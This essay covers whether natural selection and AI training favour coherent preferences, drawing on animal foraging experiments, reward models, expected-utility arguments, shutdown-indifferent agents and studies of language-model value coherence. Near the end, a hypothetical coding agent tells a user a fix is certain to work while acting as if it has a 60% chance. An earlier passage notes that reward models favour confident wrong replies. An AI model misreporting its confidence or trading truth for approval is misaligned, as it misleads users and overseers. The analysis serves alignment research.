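Facts can sometimes bear on those values too. If the commuter's only reason for wanting to read is pleasure, they can find out whether they enjoy reading on a crowded train. If their only reason for wanting to be punctual is to keep their job, they can find out whether their employer minds lateness. In each case the preference depends on a further preference and on a belief that can be true or false. Much of what people want can therefore be judged by correspondence, including many preferences that look like matters of taste. The exception is what they want for its own sake, which can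 be judged this way only if there are facts about what is worth wanting.

That point can be hard to locate. One test is whether a person would still want something if it no longer led to anything else. A runner who says she runs for her health may keep running after learning that walking would be just as good for her. She may have misreported her reasons or come to value running for itself. An observer who assumed that health was her only goal would wrongly conclude that she was wasting effort.

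Psychologists who study ecological rationality face this problem whenever they measure success. For a task such as picking the larger of two cities, the goal is clearly to be right. But Arkes and colleagues also count wealth as a measure of success, and a person who gives away most of their income will do badly on it. Researchers who use this measure have to assume either that the people they study want to be richer or that they ought to. The first assumption is factual, and they can check it by asking people about their goals, but the second is a value judgment that no study of strategies and environments can justify.

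If researchers accept whatever goals people have, a skilled fraudster whose methods suit the environment is ecologically rational, just as Caligula is coherent.

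## Whether natural selection favours coherent choice

Fitness determines which ways of choosing spread through a population, though it may be a poor standard for what people should want. Animals inherit tendencies to choose in certain ways, and those that leave more surviving offspring pass their tendencies on to more of the next generation. This process does not test whether an animal's choices obey the axioms of decision theory. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a 2025 study, states that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence".

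Selection could still produce coherence as a side effect. Suppose each option adds a fixed amount to an animal's expected number of descendants, and the animal always takes the option that adds the most. If B adds more than A, and C adds more than B, then C adds more than A, so the animal's preferences can't be circular. An animal with circular preferences would sometimes take the worse option, and the descendants of more consistent rivals would eventually outnumber its own.

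The biologist Alex Kacelnik, as Zilhão explains in *Cognition and Rationality*, calls behaviour economically rational if it is consistent and maximizes expected utility, and biologically rational if it maximizes fitness. A moth that always prefers a brighter light to a dimmer one is consistent even when it flies into a candle. Choices that look erratic can also be sensible. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities*, cite Kacelnik's examples of animals that try options with a lower immediate yield and may discover that a poor source of food has improved.

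The argument that fitness implies coherence also requires that each option have the same value whatever other options are available. Biologists have found that this isn't always true.

### A bird with two days to find food

In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can maximize its fitness and still have circular preferences. The animal in their model chooses between feeding patches while trying to avoid both starvation and predators. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen.

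A bird needs one good meal in the next two days to survive the winter. Once it has eaten, it can stay safely hidden. Each day, it can visit one of the same two patches.

| Patch | Chance of avoiding predators | Chance of finding a meal, if it avoids them | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 100% | 70% |

If the bird is still hungry on the second day, it should go to whichever patch has the higher figure in the last column. The best patch for the first day depends on how good that second-day option is.

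| Patches available | Chance of surviving from each first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%; B: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 56% | B |
| B and C | B: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 68%; C: 70% | C |
| A and C | A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%; C: 70% | A |

The bird should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Patch A is safe but usually has no food, so starting there makes sense only if the bird has a good fallback, which patch C is and patch B is not.

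The cycle appears only at certain levels of reserves. A bird that will starve unless it eats today has no use for a fallback, so it should rank the patches C, B, A.

The circular preference also depends on today's patches being the ones available tomorrow. If C will be open tomorrow regardless of which patches are open today, the bird's chance of survival is 76% if it starts in A, 70% in C and 68% in B, so the ranking is no longer circular.

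The bird is really choosing between two-day plans. "A today, then C if still hungry" has a 76% chance of success, "C today" has 70%, "B, then C" has 68%, "B on both days" has 56%, and "A, then B" has 52%. With each pair of patches, the bird picks the best plan it can carry out, so its choices between plans are coherent. Redescribing options can make any behaviour look coherent, as the traveller's three cities showed, but this redescription adds only something that affects the bird's survival. The LessWrong post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* makes the same point about preferences that depend on what will be available later.

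### Options that come and go

McNamara, Houston and Peter Trimmer published another model in 2014, in which food sources can appear or vanish while the animal is eating. The animal maximizes its rate of food intake, so the result doesn't depend on how hungry it is. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) reports that, for some food values and some chances of appearing or vanishing, an animal following the best policy again prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

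In the same model, the best choice can also break the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between two others. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose the developer has two years. House A would take one year and make $20,000, and house B would take both years and make $50,000. The developer should buy B. But suppose there is also a house C, which would take one year, make $40,000 and still be for sale next year, when A will be gone. The developer should now buy A and then C, for a total of $60,000. Adding C reverses the choice between A and B, even though the developer doesn't buy C this year.

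The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that these results were not anomalous, because the animal has more than three options once one counts the chances of each food appearing or disappearing. Tanya Latty, who studies behaviour, suggested that wild animals seldom meet two foods at once. They usually have to decide whether to eat the food in front of them or keep looking, and a rule that suits that decision may look irrational when an experimenter offers two foods side by side.

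These models show that an animal with circular preferences could be choosing well, but not that any real animal's inconsistent choices are good ones. Trimmer himself noted that error is often enough to explain inconsistent choices.

### How often animals choose inconsistently

In a 1997 experiment in Ontario, a biologist offered 12 wild gray jays a choice between raisins at different distances inside two wire-mesh tubes. The jays store food for the winter, and going further into a tube presumably seemed more dangerous to them. Each bird made 50 choices for each pair of options.

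| Nearer option | Further option | Average share of choices for the nearer option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

All 12 birds chose the nearer option more often in the first two pairs. If each option had a fixed value, they should have preferred one raisin to three at least as strongly as they preferred two to three. Instead they were almost evenly divided. Five birds chose three raisins more often than one, which made their preferences circular, but none did so by enough to rule out chance, given the number of tests. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the value the jays placed on an option depended on the alternative, but only weak evidence of a true cycle.

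The jays may have followed a rule like the tolerant car buyer's, under which one extra raisin wasn't worth a longer walk into the tube but two sometimes were. The biologist also built a model in which the birds maximize their rate of food storage but make mistakes. The model reproduced the general pattern, but the preference between one raisin and three reversed only when the simulated birds' choices were very error-prone.

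Researchers have found a clearer cycle in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers searched many combinations for likely cycles and adjusted the doses until one appeared reliably. So the experiment, like Tversky's gambles, shows that cycles are possible but not that they are common. The same species can choose coherently between foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms divided their feeding between two kinds of bacteria as if maximizing utility, even when the amounts on offer varied.

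When male fruit flies chose between pairs of females from ten inbred strains, their preferences formed a single ranking. Ten strains form 120 groups of three, and random preferences would make about 30 of those groups circular. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* also found that the males' choices led to more offspring, as one would expect if selection had shaped those choices. Bateson (2002) found that starlings' choices between food sources did not violate transitivity overall, but the birds favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when a third option was present.

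Some apparent violations come from the way researchers test animals. People can read about a new option, but animals usually have to learn about it by eating from it, which may change how hungry they are. Kacelnik and two colleagues studied this problem with starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' preference between two others when it also changed their energy reserves, but not when the researchers kept those reserves the same.

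In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys that had eaten their fill sometimes made circular choices between foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread, but they chose more consistently when hungry. A full monkey loses little by choosing the wrong food. Selection should act most strongly against inconsistency where it most reduces the number of offspring, and these results fit that expectation, though the study didn't measure offspring.

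### Inconsistency that improves accuracy

The bird's preferences are no longer circular once they are described more fully, but some useful rules produce cycles that remain even under a fuller description. In three experiments by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, people had to compare options by adding up evidence that arrived over time, and at each moment they gave less weight to whichever option looked worse.

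An extreme version of this habit would ignore the worse option's value entirely. Suppose someone sees three values for each of three options.

| Option | First value | Second value | Third value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When they compare A with B, they count A's 3 at the first moment, then B's 3 and 2, so B wins by 5 to 3. By the same method, C beats B and A beats C. They lose nothing by choosing in this cycle, because the three totals are equal.

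Ignoring the lower value at each moment helps when the brain adds random errors after taking in the values. If one option is worth 6 at each of three moments and another is worth 4, the totals are 18 and 12, and an error of 10 points could reverse the result. Someone who ignores the lower values compares 18 with 0, so the same error would not change the choice. The habit can also mislead, since it favours values of 5, 5 and 5 over values of 4, 4 and 9, which have a higher total. Tsetsos and colleagues show that it improves accuracy overall when the random errors are large enough.

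This is closer to Thorstad's trade-off than the foraging models are. The person would do better with a less noisy brain, but selection can only favour the best rule among those that brains can carry out. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* describes a family of explanations in which selection causes inconsistent choices only indirectly. Rules like this one and the jays' possible threshold would belong to that family.

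### Fish that infer rank

Some animals gain directly from fitting their information together. Males of the cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni* fight over territory, and a male that challenges a stronger rival risks injury. In 2007 Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald let males watch staged fights in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E. They then let each watcher choose between two rivals it had never seen fight each other.

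The important test was the choice between B and D. Each had won one fight and lost one, so a watcher that only counted wins would have had no reason to prefer either. The watchers spent more time near D, the weaker fish, as they would if they had inferred that B ranked above D from B ranking above C and C above D.

In *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, Hotta, Ueno and colleagues (2020) tested for the same ability without fights. They trained four cleaner wrasses, which eat parasites off other fish, on four overlapping pairs of pictures, rewarding the choice of B over A, C over B, D over C, and E over D. When the fish later saw B and D together for the first time, they chose D more often.

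Animals that live in groups have the most to gain from transitive inference. A hen that can work out its place in the pecking order by watching others avoids fights that could injure or kill it, as *Low-rank Gallus gallus domesticus chicks are better at transitive inference reasoning* explains. *Mind the fish* cites two comparisons of closely related species, one among crows and their relatives and the other among lemurs and theirs. In both, the more social species did better at transitive inference.

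These experiments test beliefs, or something like them, rather than preferences. They are good evidence that selection can favour coherence when it leads to accurate predictions. But the fish's inference works only because strength in fights is roughly transitive. If D often beat B despite losing to C, a fish that reasoned this way would pick the wrong rival.

### Whether simpler animals are more coherent

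The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that other animals often follow the axioms of rational choice better than humans do because their simpler minds make it easier. He gives three reasons. Humans notice more features of the context, such as whether an apple is the last one. They care about what an act symbolises as well as what it brings about. They also judge their own desires, as when a smoker wishes not to want a cigarette, and this can leave them with conflicting preferences.

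Zilhão describes an experiment that seems to support Stanovich. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. Human players often reject low offers as unfair. In a version for chimpanzees, the proposers almost always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost anything above zero.

But rejecting an unfair offer can be coherent. Someone who ranks a fair share first, nothing second and an insultingly small share third has consistent preferences. The experiment shows that chimpanzees act more like people who care only about their own rewards, but the axioms don't require such self-interest.

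Direct tests of consistency give Stanovich only partial support. Fruit flies are very consistent in their choice of mates, but worms are not always consistent in their choice of odours. The worms' cyclic preferences come from interactions inside single sensory neurons rather than from complicated thought, so simplicity doesn't guarantee coherence. Simplicity does remove some causes of apparent incoherence, because an animal that can't see taking the last apple as bad manners will treat it like any other apple. Humans also face more tests of consistency than other animals do, as in Thorstad's comparison of species.

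### When the environment changes

Selection adapts animals to the environments of their ancestors, so a rule can remain in use after it stops working. Suppose the bird with three patches has inherited the rule "between A and C, start with A". This gives it a 76% chance of survival as long as C stays open. If people begin to clear C every night, a bird that starts in A has to return there the next day, and its chance falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. A bird that started in C would still have a 70% chance.

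The fixed rule also makes the bird vulnerable to something like a money pump. An experimenter who changed the available pair after every choice could lead it from A to B, from B to C and back to A, with the bird using some energy on each move. A bird that understood the experimenter's schedule would avoid this cycle, because it would no longer expect the same pair to be available next time.

A coherent rule can fail just as badly. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Beside a lit road, the brightest direction is inland, so the same rule leads them away from the sea, and many die. Their choices are still transitive, since they always prefer the brighter direction, and making them more consistent would not save any turtles.

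A strange choice in the laboratory may therefore reflect a real weakness in the animal's rule, or the experiment may lack a regularity that makes the rule work in the wild. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing what the animal has reason to expect. For example, once jays learn that the pairs of options change at random from one visit to the next, their inconsistency should shrink if they value options by what they expect to find later, but not if they use a simple threshold for the difference in raisins.

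### What selection maximizes

Even when the options are fully described, selection may not favour the one with the highest average number of offspring. Suppose an organism lives for a year and then leaves offspring. One inherited strategy produces two offspring every year. Another produces one in a bad year and three in a good year, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Both average two, but after one year of each kind the first strategy has multiplied its numbers by 2 × 2 = 4, and the second by 1 × 3 = 3. If the second strategy produced 3.2 offspring in good years, it would have the higher average, but the first would still grow faster.

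The steady strategy gives better long-run growth, but an observer who assumed that the organism was maximizing its expected number of offspring would think that choosing it was a mistake. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* shows that organisms facing this kind of uncertainty will act as though bad outcomes were more likely than they are.

Sometimes natural selection doesn't maximize anything. Among side-blotched lizards in California, aggressive orange-throated males displace blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak matings with the females of orange-throated males. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so none is best. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found smaller departures from a single scale of fitness among bacteria.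 When researchers used two strains' success against a third to predict how they would do against each other, the predictions for several combinations were typically off by around 20%.

Population geneticists have long doubted that selection always increases fitness. In places with malaria, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are the healthiest, but their children don't all inherit exactly one copy. When both parents have one copy, on average one child in four has sickle-cell disease. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reviews attempts to prove a general principle that would support the idea of organisms as maximizers. Birch concludes that it may be better to look for principles that hold under particular conditions and then check whether those conditions held when a trait evolved.

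Where the conditions hold, selection favours coherence in how an animal responds overall to its usual environment, its reserves, its likely future options and its rivals. This coherence is only approximate, because brains are noisy and environments change. An observer who compares the animal's choices between A, B and C may not see it.

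## Whether AI training selects for coherence or for success

Like natural selection, AI training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the score has anything to do with coherence. But developers choose the score, so it is easier to work out what training favours than what evolution favoured. Language models usually go through three kinds of training, each with a different score.

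### What each kind of training rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This log score is a proper scoring rule, so a model does best on average by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs.

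The log score rewards predictions that match the training text, even when the text is false. Suppose the training text follows "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The model that is almost certain of the true answer does worst. A more capable model could use the rest of the document to judge whether the writer knows geography, but it would then predict "Sydney" more confidently when the writer seems careless.

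A model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, because the last step of the calculation rescales them. This makes the model coherent about what a text will say next, but not about the world. Suppose United are playing City in a match that can't be drawn, and 70% of predictions on each team's fan sites favour that team. The model with the lowest training penalty matches both sets of predictions, giving United a 70% chance in text from United's sites and City a 70% chance in text from City's. These chances add up to 140%, and changing them to add up to 100% would increase the penalty. This is consistent with the accuracy theorems, because the model is predicting two different pieces of text rather than one match.

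After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model that is 40% sure of one answer, and less sure of every other, gets the highest expected reward by giving that answer. The reward is the same whether the model sounds certain or doubtful, so it favours correct answers but not calibrated confidence.

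Coherence improves a model's score in training when an inconsistency would spoil the result. If a model writes one file that puts the day first in dates and another that puts the month first, the program will probably fail its tests, and training will make such mistakes rarer. But if the model gives conflicting answers to two separate questions and no test compares them, the conflict itself does not lower the score.

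Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. A common version gives each reply a score, r, and predicts that raters will prefer reply A to reply B with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model gives each reply a single score, so its ranking can't be circular even if the raters' preferences are. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three replies the same score. The method therefore imposes a coherent ranking on replies to the same question but loses some information about what raters wanted. It rewards approval rather than truth, and a rater who can't check a medical claim may prefer a confident wrong reply to a cautious right one.

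### The argument that success brings coherence

Some AI researchers expect that training an AI for success will also make it coherent. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system would try to become an expected-utility maximizer, because otherwise it would waste resources by its own standards. An expected-utility maximizer gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that strong enough optimization would remove any incoherence that people could detect and exploit, so a very capable agent would look to them like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever its internal workings.

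Inconsistency can waste an agent's resources even if no one runs a money pump against it, so the argument doesn't depend on one. Suppose a coding agent has an hour to fix two bugs, and both fixes earn the same reward. It spends the last ten minutes on one bug, which raises the chance of fixing it by 2 percentage points, when the same ten minutes on the other bug would have added 10 points. Over 100 such sessions, the agent fixes about eight fewer bugs than it could have.

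Reinforcement learning would favour versions of the agent that move time to the second bug until an extra minute is equally useful on both. An agent that divides its time this way acts as though it values all fixes on a single scale. This is a good reason to expect coherence only where the reward compares the results of different choices. For example, the same agent could have circular preferences among styles of poetry if those preferences had never affected its reward.

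### Whether any behaviour could count as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. If this robot counts as an expected-utility maximizer, we cannot predict anything about what a future AI system will do just from knowing that it will be one too.

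One answer is to consider only simple utility functions, or ones that concern results outside the agent. Shah argues that this adds an assumption about what the agent wants, which the coherence theorems don't supply. The same problem arose with the traveller's three cities, where an observer had to know which differences the traveller cared about. With a trained agent, the reward provides some of this information. If a chess program earns points only for winning, an observer can ignore the order in which it considered its moves and count a move that throws away a won game as a mistake. The claim that training produces coherence is then substantive, but only for the kinds of results that the reward covered.

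Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 that the theorems don't apply well to real-world behaviour. They concern hypothetical choices between options with given probabilities, but a real agent never faces exactly the same situation twice. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world, an agent that cares about how it gets there, such as whether it keeps its promises, can look incoherent. If an outcome is a whole history, Shah's objection applies again.

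Observers can still detect waste without seeing an exact cycle. A warehouse robot that carries one box back and forth between two rooms all day uses power and achieves nothing its owner is likely to want. This doesn't prove that the robot is incoherent. It might value the walking, just as the foraging bird with circular preferences had good reasons for its choices. But a developer who wants boxes delivered would train the habit away. Ngo's objection therefore counts more against inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour than against expecting training to reduce waste.

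### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the more precise objection that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. A dominated choice leaves the agent with something it likes less than what it could have had. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

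Suppose an agent that books holidays has no preference between a hotel and a cottage, even when one of them includes free breakfast. If it were indifferent between the two, adding breakfast to one would make it prefer that one. It does prefer any place with breakfast to the same place without. It might swap a hotel with breakfast for a cottage, and then the cottage for the same hotel without breakfast. It would consider each swap acceptable but end up worse off than it started.

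Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up the hotel with breakfast can't then accept the hotel without it, so it avoids the loss and still has no preference between hotels and cottages. Gustafsson would reject this rule because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. His objection is about what rationality requires, and training could still favour an agent that uses a record of its past choices, which developers can easily provide.

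John Wentworth and David Lorell answered in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences still miss out on improvements. Suppose a coin toss decides which place the agent has booked, and someone then offers it a trade.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Place already booked | Hotel without breakfast | Cottage without breakfast |
| Place offered in exchange | Cottage with breakfast | Hotel with breakfast |

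An agent that keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference will refuse both trades. But a plan to accept both would give it the same 50% chance of a hotel or a cottage, with breakfast either way. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that such agents have an incentive to complete their preferences. The example better supports a narrower conclusion, that the agent needs to make a plan before the toss and keep to it. It can do this without deciding whether hotels are better than cottages.

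Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a more direct reason to expect complete preferences, because the reward is a single number. If cottages earn 5 and hotels earn 6, training teaches the agent to choose hotels. But developers can design the reward to avoid this. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently without preferring a longer or shorter time before shutdown. They did this by reducing the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length of time. Whether capable agents will have complete preferences therefore depends on which outcomes developers compare in training and how they reward them, and the theorems alone don't settle it.

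### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The researchers gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome, x, varies around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

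Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If these averages can accurately predict a language model's choices, its preferences fit something close to a single ranking.

The fit improved as models got larger. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes produced a circular preference. Choosing by coin toss would produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are circular. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in the training data.

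Critics dispute whether such measurements are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that minor changes in how the options were presented could change models' answers to questions about values. *Utility Engineering* reduced one such effect by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results. But a model that always picks the first option would then appear indifferent between all the outcomes, which is perfectly coherent. A model forced to choose also can't answer that two outcomes are equally good, so a slight leaning can look like a real preference.

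Even a stable ranking doesn't show that training selected for coherence. People who write about outcomes mostly agree on how to rank many pairs of them. Almost everyone, for example, would rather lose a small sum than see a city destroyed. A model that predicts such text well will rank these outcomes in much the same way each time. Better prediction could therefore explain much of the improvement with scale, even if training put no pressure on models to avoid exploitable choices. The results are fairly good evidence that capable models' average answers to short questions fit a ranking, but weaker evidence that this ranking guides what the models do in long tasks.

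### How much of a model's error varies between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer tasks and found that more capable models are not consistently more coherent. They use "coherent" in a different sense, however. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into squared bias and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for simple rules, but with variance between runs instead of between samples. They define error-incoherence as:

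total variance / total error

Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their scale runs from 0, for a model that makes exactly the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. All these models are now more than a year old and well behind the best ones.

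Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this rise. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more error-incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Telling models to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

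The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less error-incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

A model can become more error-incoherent while its answers become less variable, as these invented figures show.

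| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had both lower bias and lower variance, but bias fell faster as the models grew. They improved more quickly at locating the lowest point than at following a steady path to it.

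Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Averaging ten independent answers from the larger model in the table would reduce its variance to 0.01 and its error-incoherence to about 9%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, using groups of up to 32. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

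Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. The finding about longer reasoning supports this, provided that the score closely matches what people want, as they believe it did in their tasks. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models become more capable, because training would remove the other errors.

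### Why these findings need not conflict

*Utility Engineering* tests whether a model's choices between different pairs of outcomes fit one ranking. Error-incoherence measures how much a model's errors on the same task vary between attempts, which is closer to unreliability than to incoherence in that sense. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

The methods also treat random variation differently. *Utility Engineering* combines repeated answers to estimate how often a model prefers each outcome, while Hägele and colleagues measure how much repeated answers differ. Each question in *Utility Engineering* also calls for one short choice, whereas variation can build up over a task with dozens of steps. A larger model could therefore have a clearer ranking of outcomes and still make less predictable mistakes on a difficult programming task.

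Neither method tests whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar's Dutch-book experiment tested this and found that training for better performance had left some newer models much less coherent than others.

### Whether success requires an accurate model of the world

Theory links success more strongly to accurate beliefs than to coherent preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The agent's choices are enough for someone else to reconstruct how the environment responds to its actions.

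The reconstruction method is similar to inferring someone's credences from the bets they accept. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability p. An observer tells an agent that it will pull the lever n times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action shows its choice. If p is 0.7 and n is 100, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The observer can vary k to find where the agent switches, which should be close to 70.

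The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. One of the two goals has at least a 50% chance of success, so the agent must never choose a goal with less than a (1 − δ)/2 chance. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a result can be far from its average, then implies that the observer's estimate of p is wrong by no more than about:

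√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the largest error is about 22 percentage points with 10 pulls, 7 points with 100 and 2 points with 1,000. With a single pull, the formula allows an error of 68 points, so the choice reveals almost nothing. An agent needs an accurate model only if it can achieve goals that depend on many steps.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which real agents seldom can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to cases that involve randomness. The result also depends on the agent doing well at every goal in a large set, including odd ones about how often a door opens. An agent with a narrower job can manage with a narrower model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*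 (2026) makes a similar point, that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality relevant to its purpose. A delivery robot, for instance, doesn't need to model the colour of the doors it passes.

Some developers train models to predict their environment directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that general agents need world models, but criticizes research on language-model agents for concentrating almost entirely on choosing actions. It describes a language model trained to predict what will happen after an agent acts. The model can serve as a simulator or as part of the agent.

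The theorem is good evidence that broad success requires one kind of correspondence. It also implies some coherence, because probabilities that are all close to the true ones can't be far from coherent. But it applies to the probabilities implied by an agent's actions, which may differ from the ones it states. A coding agent might allocate its time as though a fix had a 60% chance of working and then tell the user that the fix is certain to work. If the reward depends only on the fix, training doesn't directly affect what the agent tells the user. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has fixed preferences, since it concerns an agent that pursues whichever goal someone sets.

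### When better prediction and greater success come apart

In November 2026, a proposal by OpenAI started a dispute about whether prediction is a good measure of an AI model's abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most advances in AI come from harnessing a model trained to predict or, equivalently, compress a large body of data, and recommended that developers compare models by perplexity. Log-perplexity, which developers also call pretraining loss, is the average log penalty for predicting the next token, and lower is better.

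Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the core of the proposal, which is that developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7.

OpenAI's figures give some support to the view that better prediction brings greater abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity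 fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

However, models also improved greatly even when their predictions hardly did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before answering. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that such reasoning does not lower perplexity.

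Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss would miss what models learn at that stage. Anthropic also published scores on its own index of general capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
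| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

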